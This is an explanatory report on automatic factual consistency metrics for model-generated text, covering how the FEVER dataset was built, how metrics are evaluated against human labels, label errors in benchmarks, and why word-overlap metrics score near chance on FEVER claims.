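# Factual consistency metrics for generated text: word overlap, entailment and model-based scoring on FEVER-style claims

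## What is being measured, and what a FEVER-style claim is

A factual consistency metric is an automatic test of whether a source supports a piece of text. Developers run these metrics on text that language models write from a document, such as a summary of a news article or an answer based on search results. The models sometimes add or change a detail, and catching this by hand is slow and expensive. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about four dollars to have freelancers check each short machine-written biography against Wikipedia. FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a standard dataset for testing the metrics, is a set of short statements that people wrote from Wikipedia and other people then checked against it.

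### Consistency is not truth

The claim is the statement being tested, and the grounding text is the text that has to support it. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022), a comparison of metrics on eleven datasets, defines a claim as factually consistent when all its factual information agrees with the grounding text. Opinions and small talk do not count. In practice, this standard is stricter than "consistent" suggests, because a claim that the grounding text neither supports nor contradicts also counts as inconsistent.

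Factuality, by contrast, is whether a claim is true in the world, whatever the grounding text contains. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. Two one-sentence summaries, one by a journalist and one by a model, placed the election in 2016. The year is correct but appears nowhere in the article. A true claim can also contradict its source. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, the passage describes water as having a smell, so the true claim "water is odorless" contradicts it. If a source contains a mistake, a claim that repeats the mistake is consistent but false.

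Honovich and colleagues measure consistency with a given text rather than truth because judgements about the real world vary with the judge's knowledge and beliefs, while the text is the same for everyone. Maynez and colleagues were less strict about summaries, and accepted added background knowledge if it was correct and improved the summary. But when they had people check summaries from the models of the time, over 90% of the additions with no basis in the article were wrong, so a metric that penalized every addition would seldom have penalized a true one. That figure dates from 2020, and even then the models with the most pretraining made the largest share of correct additions. A strict metric will probably penalize more true details as models learn more facts.

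Researchers use different terms for the same idea, and the same term for different ideas. Many papers write "faithful" or "grounded" where this report writes "consistent". Ji and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that some researchers use "factuality" for agreement with the source and others for agreement with the world. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of language-model errors, argues for keeping these two meanings separate, because a model can reproduce its training data correctly and still be wrong if the facts have since changed.

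### One form, three families

However they work inside, the metrics share a form. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCheck*, write it as a function

$$M(D, c) = z$$

where *D* is the grounding text, *c* the claim and *z* a number, usually between 0 and 1. To turn the number into a verdict, the user picks a threshold, often 0.5, and calls the claim supported if *z* lies above it. The two inputs are not interchangeable. A grounding text may contain a great deal that the claim leaves out, and the claim is none the worse for it; a claim with one detail more than the grounding text fails.

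Three families of metric fill in the function differently:

- **N-gram overlap.** An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and these metrics count how many such runs the claim and the grounding text share. The count needs no trained model and takes no account of meaning.
- **Natural language inference (NLI).** NLI is the task of classifying whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The metric takes the grounding text as premise and the claim as hypothesis, and its score is the probability that a trained model assigns to entailment.
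- **Scoring by other trained models.** Some of these compare numerical representations of the two texts, or generate questions from the claim and look for the answers in the grounding text. Others put the question directly, either to a small model fine-tuned for checking (a trained checker) or to a general large language model with a suitable prompt (an LLM judge).

### How FEVER was made

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER* to be large enough to train and test systems that verify statements against text. It has 185,445 claims, while earlier collections with usable evidence had a few hundred. They sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Fifty annotators, all native speakers of US English, then completed the dataset in two stages.

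In the first stage, an annotator received one sentence and wrote claims from it, each containing a single piece of information about the subject of the page. The annotator also saw the opening sentence of every page the original sentence linked to. This was a compromise between claims that merely reworded the sentence, which would be too easy to verify, and claims that drew freely on the annotator's own knowledge, which might be impossible to verify from Wikipedia. For example, given a sentence listing India's neighbours and the opening sentence of the page on China, an annotator could write that India borders the world's most populous country.

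The annotator then altered each claim in up to six ways. The guidelines illustrate them with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

| Mutation | Altered claim |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negation | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitution by something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitution by something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
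| More specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| More general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

The type of mutation does not determine a claim's label. A paraphrase or generalisation of a true claim stays true, but a substitution can produce either a true or a false claim. A claim altered to say that Obama visited France, for example, is still true, because he did. Negation gave the most trouble because most annotators in the trials could think of little beyond inserting "not". Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this, since such stock wording can give away the label.

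In a second stage, an annotator who had not seen the source sentence therefore looked for evidence for or against each claim, original or altered. The annotator knew which page the claim came from, saw the introductions of that page and the pages it linked to, and could add any other Wikipedia page. The annotator then labelled the claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, the annotator had to record the sentences that justified the verdict. NotEnoughInfo was for claims that nothing in Wikipedia could settle. Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting.

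The line between Refuted and NotEnoughInfo is not always clear. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) reproduces a FEVER claim that the character Rogue appears in Canadian comic books. The claim is labelled Refuted because a sentence in the evidence places her in American ones. Yet Thorne and colleagues wanted "Shakira is Canadian" to be labelled NotEnoughInfo when the evidence describes her only as Colombian, since people can hold two citizenships and annotators were not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. A character can presumably appear in both countries' comics too, so the same reasoning would make the Rogue claim NotEnoughInfo. Work on consistency metrics mostly avoids this problem by merging the two labels into "inconsistent".

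How far can one trust the labels? Thorne and colleagues had five annotators label each of 7,506 claims and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here *P*<sub>observed</sub> is the share of annotator pairs that agree, and *P*<sub>chance</sub> is the share that would agree if everyone assigned labels at random with the same overall frequencies. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. FEVER's kappa is 0.6841. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and this kappa would mean that two annotators agreed on about 79% of claims. Thorne and colleagues compare it with 0.7 on an earlier NLI dataset, whose annotators had an easier task because they were given the premise to judge. Tang and colleagues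 report kappas of 0.51 and 0.70 for their own annotators on two sets of examples, and describe that range as moderate to substantial agreement.

FEVER's labels are mostly accurate, but its evidence is incomplete. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves and found only four with the wrong label. More often, the label was right but the recorded sentences were insufficient to support it. They also gave 1% of the data to expert annotators, who had no time limit and searched all of Wikipedia. The ordinary annotators, who were advised to spend two or three minutes on each claim, had found 72.36% of the evidence that the experts found. So some claims are labelled NotEnoughInfo because the annotators didn't find the right page.

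### Finding evidence and judging it

In the full FEVER task set by Thorne and colleagues, a system receives only a claim and must find the relevant Wikipedia pages, select the sentences that matter and then decide on a label. A consistency metric is given the grounding text and performs only the last step.

The official measure for the full task, the FEVER score, covers all three. A system gets credit for a Supported or Refuted claim only if it gives the right label and returns at least one complete set of evidence, meaning every sentence in a group that together supports or refutes the claim. One claim in the dataset is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. To verify it, a system needs one sentence locating the riots in Los Angeles County and another giving that county's population rank. It gets no credit if it gives the right label but returns only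 one of these sentences. About one claim in six needs more than one sentence. NotEnoughInfo claims require no evidence, so a program that always gave that answer would score 33.33% on the balanced test set.

Requiring evidence lowers scores substantially. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the right label for 50.91% of test claims, but scored only 31.87% when it also had to produce the evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports a best FEVER score of 64.21% in the first public competition, against a label accuracy of 68.21%. The score can also unfairly penalize a system for retrieving valid evidence that the annotators missed, as happened in 210 of a sample of 961 errors by the first system.

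Most of that first system's errors came from its search for evidence. Its judging component labelled 80.82% of the development claims correctly when given the annotated sentences, but 52.09% when given sentences the system had found. Later work still finds a gap. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran a current open-weights model on 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when they replaced small stores of annotated evidence with the full collections, which for Wikipedia meant about twenty million passages. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced retrieved evidence with annotated evidence on other fact-checking datasets, and scores rose by 14 to 22 points.

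A system can retrieve the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. One claim in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues denies that Labor Day can honour workers' contributions. The system retrieved the sentence that refutes it, and the model reached the right conclusion in its written reasoning but then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check detected the mismatch and changed the answer to "not enough information". A complete system's errors can come from the search, the judgement or the program around them, while a consistency metric covers only the judgement. A FEVER score is therefore not comparable with a metric's accuracy on FEVER claims.

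Cutting FEVER down to the narrower task requires finding text to pair with NotEnoughInfo claims, which have no annotated evidence. Thorne and colleagues tried a random Wikipedia sentence and a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. Their model reached 88.00% with the random sentences and the 80.82% already mentioned with the related ones. An unrelated sentence is an easy sign that a claim lacks support, and the choice of text alone changed the result by seven points.

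### FEVER claims and model-written sentences

Under the guidelines, a FEVER claim is a single sentence about a single fact. It names its subject instead of using a pronoun, so a reader can understand it without context, and it contains no hedges such as "might be" or "it is reported that". Claims average 9.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The evidence averages 59 tokens in the version that Honovich and colleagues use, compared with more than 300 for the news articles in their summarization datasets. When a FEVER claim is wrong, it is usually because a person deliberately changed one thing.

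Language models do not write short, self-contained, single-fact claims like FEVER's unless told to. The mostly model-written claims that Tang and colleagues collected from ten datasets average between 11 and 58 words, depending on the dataset. Many also depend on the sentences around them. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven of the datasets to stand alone, it changed between 11% and 57% of them. Model-written sentences also tend to contain several facts. Min and colleagues split text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and counted an average of 4.4 per ChatGPT sentence. In 40% of the sentences, some of the facts were supported and others were not. A metric that returns one number for such a sentence has to give it a low score even if only one fact in four is unsupported. This problem rarely arises with FEVER claims because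 they usually state a single fact.

Splitting the text into claims first brings it closer to FEVER's format, but how close depends on the subject. In *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for checking long answers, claims extracted from model-written biographies averaged 7 words, and claims from GPT-4's answers to requests for simple explanations averaged 12. Some of the longer claims could not be cut without losing part of their meaning. Results on FEVER should carry over best to biographies and similar lists of plain facts, and less well to explanations, where the connection between two facts is often what needs checking.

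## How a metric is tested against human judgement

Researchers test a consistency metric on examples that people have already labelled. Until about 2022, most of them compared the metric with human ratings at the level of whole systems. They averaged the metric's scores and the human ratings for each of several text-generating systems, then calculated how strongly the two sets of averages were correlated.

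This system-level correlation helps someone choose between two summarizers, but it can hide a metric's complete failure on individual examples. Suppose three systems each write 100 summaries, of which 10, 30 and 50 contain errors. A metric flags 10 summaries from the first system, 30 from the second and 50 from the third, but all the summaries it flags are correct. The correlation is perfect, even though the metric found none of the errors. No real metric fails this completely, but averaging cancels ordinary mistakes in the same way. The correlation also uses few data points. SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, has 1,600 summaries but provides only 16 points for a system-level correlation, one for each system.

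Honovich and colleagues argue in *TRUE* for evaluating metrics example by example, because someone who wants to remove bad examples from training data, or warn a reader about one sentence, needs to know how often a metric is right about a single text.

### Three measures for single examples

ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a metric scores a random consistent example above a random inconsistent one, with ties counting as half. For $n_c$ consistent examples with scores $s_a$ and $n_i$ inconsistent examples with scores $s_b$,

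$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_c\,n_i}\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\left[\mathbb{1}(s_a > s_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(s_a = s_b)\right]$$

where the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a metric gives three consistent claims scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three inconsistent claims scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a consistent claim with an inconsistent one. The claim at 0.9 scores higher than all three inconsistent claims, and the claims at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 78%. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of consistent claims accepted against the share of inconsistent claims accepted as the threshold falls from 1 to 0, and the area under it is also 7/9.

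Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it can't show whether a particular threshold works. If the metric halved all six scores, the AUC would still be 7/9, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 would reject every claim.

Balanced accuracy measures the verdicts at a chosen threshold:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{consistent claims accepted}}{\text{all consistent claims}} + \frac{\text{inconsistent claims rejected}}{\text{all inconsistent claims}}\right)$$

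At a threshold of 0.5, the metric in the example correctly classifies two of the three consistent claims and two of the three inconsistent ones, so its balanced accuracy is 2/3. Ordinary accuracy is also 2/3 here, but the two measures can differ when one label is more common. In the version of FEVER that *TRUE* uses, 35.1% of examples are consistent. A program that labelled every example inconsistent would have an accuracy of 64.9% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

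Macro F1 also needs a threshold. For each label, precision is the share of the metric's verdicts with that label that are right, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the metric finds. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 averages the results for both labels:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{macro } F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{consistent}} + F_1^{\text{inconsistent}}}{2}$$

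In the worked example, all of these quantities are 2/3. The program that labels everything inconsistent would get a macro F1 of about 39% on FEVER, because its F1 for the consistent label is zero.

Unlike balanced accuracy, macro F1 changes with the mix of labels. A metric that correctly classifies two thirds of the consistent claims and two thirds of the inconsistent ones has a balanced accuracy of 67% on any dataset. Its macro F1 is also 67% when the labels are equally common, but only 54% when 10.2% of the examples are consistent, as in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated. Macro F1 scores from datasets with different mixes of labels are therefore not comparable.

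### What tuning the threshold does to the results

In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 makes the metric accept the consistent claim that scored 0.4 and changes no other verdict. Balanced accuracy rises from 2/3 to 5/6, although the metric's scores stay the same. Part of such a gain is luck if researchers pick the threshold on the examples used for the final score, so they usually pick it on a development set and report results on a separate test set. Honovich and colleagues did this for the five of their datasets that have an open test set, which do not include FEVER. They chose the threshold that gave the highest geometric mean of the two shares that balanced accuracy averages.

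Tuning a separate threshold for each dataset still requires labelled examples of the same kind of text. Many users have none and must apply one threshold to everything. Suppose a metric scores consistent dialogue replies 0.4 and inconsistent ones 0.2, but scores consistent FEVER claims 0.9 and inconsistent ones 0.6. It makes no mistakes with a threshold tuned for each dataset, but with a threshold of 0.5 for both, it rejects every reply and accepts every claim, so its balanced accuracy is 50% on each. AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, because researchers usually calculate it on one dataset at a time, and here it would be 100% on both. Published AUCs and tuned accuracies are best read as what a metric could achieve once its threshold has been tuned to the data.

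### The design of TRUE

Honovich and colleagues compared 12 metrics from all three families on 11 existing datasets: five of summaries, three of dialogue replies, two of claims for fact verification and one of paraphrases. For metrics that normally compare a text with a human-written reference answer, they used the grounding text instead. They mainly report AUCs on the development sets, and they test whether the best metric on each dataset beats the second best by more than chance.

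TRUE reduces several labelling schemes to a yes or no so that results can be compared across datasets. SummEval's raters scored consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counted as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5. In three other summarization datasets, every sentence of a summary had to pass a majority vote. The paraphrase dataset kept its existing labels, although a sentence that leaves out a detail is consistent with the original without being a paraphrase of it. TRUE accepts this mismatch because the non-paraphrases in that dataset usually contradict the original. The share of consistent examples in the converted datasets ranged from 10.2% to 81.6%, which is one reason to prefer a measure that does not depend on that share.

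FEVER contributes 18,209 examples, with the Refuted and NotEnoughInfo labels merged. Honovich and colleagues exclude FEVER and VitaminC from the average they use to rank the metrics because one of the NLI metrics was trained on VitaminC, a dataset built from revisions to Wikipedia that also contains examples derived from FEVER.

### The text paired with NotEnoughInfo claims

NotEnoughInfo claims have no annotated evidence, so their difficulty depends on the text paired with them. *TRUE* uses a version of FEVER converted to the NLI format. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that the evidence in this version comes from an earlier retrieval system.

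*Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018) describes that system, which is closely related to the winner of the first FEVER competition. The system finds candidate pages by matching keywords, uses a neural network to rank pages with ambiguous titles, and uses a similar network to score the pages' sentences and keep up to five. Nie, Chen and Bansal trained the part that judges claims on the annotated evidence for Supported and Refuted claims. For NotEnoughInfo claims, they sampled three to five sentences from the ones the system had found. When they instead used sentences chosen by a simpler word-matching method, F1 on NotEnoughInfo claims fell from 63.3 to 56.3.

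Sentences found in this way tend to be close to the claim. In Hugging Face's *nli fever*, a public copy of the converted dataset, one NotEnoughInfo claim is that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100 in 2003. The paired text gives the chart position but no year. Another claim is that System of a Down "briefly disbanded in limbo", and its text says that the band briefly disbanded in August 2006. A metric has to detect that one detail is missing from a text that otherwise matches.

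A few NotEnoughInfo claims in the public copy have no text, and any reasonable metric would reject them. Some may be missing from *TRUE*, since it has fewer examples than the 19,998 claims in FEVER's development set.

Pairing a claim with retrieved text can also make its label wrong. FEVER's labels are based on Wikipedia as a whole, while a metric is given only the paired text. The claim that Afghanistan is the source of the Kushan dynasty is labelled NotEnoughInfo, but the retrieved sentence describes the land as the source from which the Kushans and several other dynasties rose. A metric that accepted this claim would be marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

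Merging Refuted and NotEnoughInfo in a yes-or-no test also lets a metric confuse "contradicted" with "not mentioned" without losing points. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested an NLI model on FEVER claims paired with sentences from the right Wikipedia page or from other, mostly irrelevant pages. The model predicted far more contradictions for sentences from the other pages than for those from the right page, although a sentence about a different subject seldom contradicts the claim.

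### Mistakes in the human labels

When a metric disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong. Honovich and colleagues read 80 examples where all three of their best metrics disagreed with the label, and found that 35 of the labels were wrong. They also found wrong labels in 27 of 100 examples where only one or two of the three metrics disagreed with the label, and in 10 of 100 examples chosen at random.

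The first two rates are high because of how Honovich and colleagues chose the examples. When several good metrics contradict a label, the label is likely to be wrong. The random sample better represents the whole collection, although with only 100 examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. FEVER's labels are probably more accurate than these, because Thorne and colleagues found few errors in their own check. But that check used the annotators' evidence, so it would not catch mismatches like the Kushan example.

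Random labelling errors shrink the differences between metrics. Suppose that a share *a* of the examples labelled consistent are really inconsistent, that a share *b* of those labelled inconsistent are really consistent, and that these errors have nothing to do with the metric's scores. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - a - b)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

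If both shares are 10%, a perfect metric has a measured AUC of 90%, and a metric with a true AUC of 80% has a measured AUC of 74%. The order of the metrics stays the same, but it can change if the errors favour some metrics over others, for example if one metric was trained on similar labels and learned the same mistakes.

### An audit of fourteen benchmarks

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested how much such errors affect rankings, using examples from 14 benchmarks. Eleven belong to LLM-AggreFact, compiled by Tang and colleagues, who also made the trained checker MiniCheck. The others are SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (multi-hop claims about Wikipedia) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex material).

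Seo and colleagues first used a language model to discard statements that no one could check without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They then used a word-overlap test to remove statements copied from the document. Together, the two filters removed about 45% of the examples. After the labels were balanced, 1,749 examples remained.

Rereading every example would have taken too long, so a pipeline picked out the suspicious ones. Four large language models each gave a verdict on every example and explained it. In 40% of the examples, at least one verdict differed from the human label. Three judges, all built on a smaller language model, then assessed the explanations. The first checked that the explanation covered every important part of the statement, the second that the verdict followed from the reasoning, and the third that each step was sound. The pipeline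 kept only the examples that passed all three checks, which left 344 for people to read.

Two authors read each of the 344 examples, which took about four minutes each. They judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything in the example was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they concluded that the original label was wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, they recorded a model error. They counted the remaining examples as ambiguous.

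Using this procedure, Seo and colleagues found that 117 of the 1,749 examples (6.7%) were mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The models were wrong on the other 68. They corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate set, GrayFacts, leaving a cleaned benchmark, ClearFacts. Context was the most common source of ambiguity (38%), as when a document gives only part of a person's name. Wording with more than one reading accounted for 30%, missing knowledge for 20% and rounded numbers for 10%.

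The two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the 344 examples in the first round. This is much lower than the agreement usually reported for such labels, but the pipeline had selected these examples because a model and a person already disagreed on them. Some of the annotators' disagreements were probably slips. In 106 cases, they differed on whether the reasoning was correct although neither saw anything debatable, and Seo and colleagues reviewed these cases in a second round.

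Seo and colleagues warn against applying their error rates to the full benchmarks. Their first filter removed many ambiguous statements, and its effect varied widely between benchmarks. In a separate trial with 100 examples from each, it rejected 6 from one and 85 from another. Balancing the labels changed the mix of examples further. No one reread the 80% of examples that the pipeline did not flag, so any mistake shared by the human annotators and all four models remains uncorrected.

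The rate of ambiguous examples also differs between benchmarks. One of the 90 examples from SciFact was ambiguous, as were 19 of the 300 from Hover and 14 of the 100 from ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions. SciFact and Hover have the claims most like FEVER's, so FEVER's rate may be lower than the overall rate.

Cleaning the data raised the macro F1 of all nine models in the comparison by 8 to 13 points, and four of them changed places:

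| Model | Macro F1 before cleaning | Place | Macro F1 after cleaning | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, but this change in rank is less precise than it looks. With 1,590 examples left, each score has a margin of error of at least a point, so MiniCheck and the fourth-place model are effectively tied. The change relative to OpenAI's o1 is more substantial, with MiniCheck going from 0.7 points ahead before the cleaning to 4.2 points behind afterwards.

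The pipeline probably explains part of this change. People reread an example only if a large language model had disagreed with its label, so corrections could only move labels towards the models' verdicts. To avoid bias, Seo and colleagues excluded from the ranking the four models that had checked the labels. But o1 comes from the same developer as two of them and may well judge some claims in the same way. The corrections were less likely to help MiniCheck, a small model fine-tuned for this one task.

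The same selection could explain a result on GrayFacts that Seo and colleagues found unintuitive. Against the original labels, o1 has a macro F1 of 9.4, far below random guessing, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B has 13.5 and MiniCheck 30.9. GrayFacts contains only examples on which a strong language model had rejected the original label, so similar models were bound to score badly. Seo and colleagues instead suggest that different benchmarks label ambiguous cases by different rules. Agreement between the two best models in the ranking, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is better evidence that the examples are ambiguous. They gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts, and neither was used to select the examples.

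### How often people agree

Agreement can be high when annotators are given both the claim and the text to judge it by. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators applied FEVER's three labels to claims taken from language models' answers, at about $7.50 per claim. Two more people then relabelled 50 of the claims using the passage on which the original label was based, and all three labels matched for 94% of them. Unlike FEVER's annotators, these two did not have to search for evidence, so their task was the same as a consistency metric's.

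*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 90.3% of 300 model answers, with a kappa of 0.808. They judged factual correctness and looked for outside evidence when the reference answer did not settle a claim, so the figure measures agreement on factuality rather than consistency. One annotator supplied the labels for all 900 items in the benchmark. The second annotator's labels were used only to measure agreement, not to correct the first annotator's mistakes.

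Even careful annotators will assign different labels if they follow different rules. *VISTA* (2025), which presents a method for checking dialogue, relabelled existing datasets, and the new labels differed from the originals in 26.4% of turns. It newly marked 52 turns as unverifiable. Of these, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims, but the other 18 were mostly opinions or expressions of uncertainty, which some labelling schemes count as errors and others ignore.

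Vague questions also reduce agreement. In *The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026), raters used a scale to score how faithful a model's reasoning was to the evidence. Kappa was at most 0.018, barely better than chance, among ten raters on 30 FEVER items and three raters on 200 SciFact items. Scoring faithfulness leaves much more to personal judgement than deciding whether a text supports a claim, and the samples were small, so the result is weak evidence against support labels.

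A checker's score can also depend on who labels the claims. In an audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators judged claims against web results and, for biographies, Wikipedia passages. The first annotator's agreement with the automatic labels was 5 to 12 points higher than the second's, depending on the set of automatic labels. That is more than the 4.2 points that separated o1 from MiniCheck on ClearFacts.

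## N-gram overlap: counting shared words

The oldest metrics count the words that a claim shares with its grounding text. Researchers designed them for other tasks: BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations, and ROUGE in 2004 to score summaries. On FEVER claims, they do no better than guessing.

### Three ways of counting

Token-level F1 ignores the order of the words. Let $m$ be the number of words that the two texts share, counting a repeated word only as often as it occurs in both, and let $|c|$ and $|D|$ be the lengths of the claim and the grounding text in words. Precision is the share of the claim's words that the grounding text contains, and recall is the share of the grounding text's words that the claim contains:

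$$P = \frac{m}{|c|}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{|D|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2m}{|c|+|D|}$$

ROUGE-L takes account of order. It replaces $m$ with $\ell$, the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If precision and recall have equal weight,

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{|c|+|D|}$$

BLEU-4 looks for longer runs. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, $p_n$ is the share of the claim's n-grams that also occur in the other text. BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four shares by a brevity penalty:

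$$\text{BLEU-4} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-|D|/|c|}\right)\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

The penalty stops a translation system from getting a high score by producing only the few words it is sure of.

### From reference to grounding text

In translation and summarization, n-gram overlap metrics compare a model's output with a human-written reference, which a good output should roughly match in content and length. A consistency test such as *TRUE* compares the output with the grounding text instead.

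This makes length a problem, because a grounding text is usually much longer than the claim. In FEVER, the median claim has 8 words and the median evidence 44. A claim copied word for word from evidence of that length has a precision of 100% but a token F1 of only 0.31. If the evidence had 19 words, the same claim would get 0.59. The brevity penalty lowers the score even more, multiplying it by about 0.01 at the median lengths. Both metrics therefore partly measure the length of the evidence, which has nothing to do with whether it supports the claim.

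### A false claim that outscores a true one

Precision avoids the length problem, but it can still score a refuted claim above a supported one. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah et al., 2019) reprints two FEVER claims that show this. The first is "Telemundo is a English-language television network" (the grammatical slip is in the dataset). Its evidence begins "Telemundo (telemundo) is an American Spanish-language terrestrial television network", so the label is Refuted. The second, "Aristotle spent time in Athens", is Supported because the evidence says he joined Plato's Academy in Athens as a teenager and stayed until he was thirty-seven.

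The Telemundo claim shares four of its six words with the evidence: "Telemundo", "is", "television" and "network". The Aristotle claim shares two of five, "in" and "Athens". The evidence calls Aristotle "he" and conveys that he spent time in the city without using "spent" or "time".

| Claim | Label | Words shared | Token F1 | Bigrams shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemundo is a English-language television network | Refuted | 4 of 6 (67%) | 0.32 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
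| Aristotle spent time in Athens | Supported | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0.14 | 1 of 4 (25%) |

ROUGE-L gives the same scores as token F1 here, because the shared words come in the same order in both texts. Any threshold low enough to accept the true claim also accepts the false one.

Scoring by bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, doesn't correct the ranking of the two claims. It also makes the result depend on punctuation. If the brackets around the second "telemundo" count as tokens, "Telemundo is" no longer occurs in the evidence, and the false claim's score drops to one matching bigram in five, just below the true claim's. Without some adjustment for zero counts, BLEU-4 gives both claims a score of 0 because neither shares a run of three words with its evidence.

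Schuster and colleagues also wrote a counterpart to each claim and each piece of evidence, which makes it possible to change one fact at a time. "Telemundo is a Spanish-language television network" is true according to the original evidence and has five of its six words in common with it, one more than the false version. But both versions have the same two bigrams in common with the evidence, because the word "terrestrial" separates "Spanish-language" from "television" there. In the new evidence for Aristotle, he missed the chance to join the Academy in Athens "and never visited the place". The claim that he spent time there is now false, but it still shares two of its five words with the evidence. Its token F1 rises from 0.14 to 0.15 because the new evidence is two words shorter.

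Counting shared words can favour the true version when two claims differ in a single word, but it fails when claims with different wording have to meet the same threshold. In an eight-word claim, a wrong word and a harmless synonym each lower precision by an eighth, and a paraphrase usually replaces several words. Longer n-grams increase both penalties, because one changed word can break two of the claim's seven bigrams and four of its five 4-grams, whether or not the meaning changes. Word overlap works better on longer texts, where differences in wording tend to average out and an invented passage usually brings in several words that the source lacks. FEVER's annotators, however, produced many short claims with only one altered word.

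### Results on FEVER and elsewhere

On FEVER, *TRUE* reports an AUC of 51.8 for token F1, 49.9 for ROUGE-L and 51.1 for BLEU-4, where guessing would give 50. The average ROUGE-L score is 0.174 for consistent claims and 0.179 for inconsistent ones, so false and unsupported claims overlap slightly more with their evidence than true ones.

How the dataset was built probably explains much of this. True and altered claims share much of their vocabulary, and the text retrieved for NotEnoughInfo claims tends to overlap heavily with those claims.

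Results on other datasets depend on what kind of error is common in them:

| Dataset | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (claims) | 51.8 | 49.9 | 51.1 |
| VitaminC (claims) | 61.4 | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 51.1 | 82.2 | 77.3 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 86.4 | 86.4 | 84.6 |

Many of the false paraphrases in PAWS come from swapping words. In one example, Tommy Lee produces some tracks and Michael Beinhorn plays drums in the original sentence, and the false version swaps their names. Because such pairs contain nearly the same words, token F1 does little better than guessing, while ROUGE-L and BLEU detect the change in order. Sensitivity to word order helps little on FEVER, where the usual error is a different word rather than a different order.

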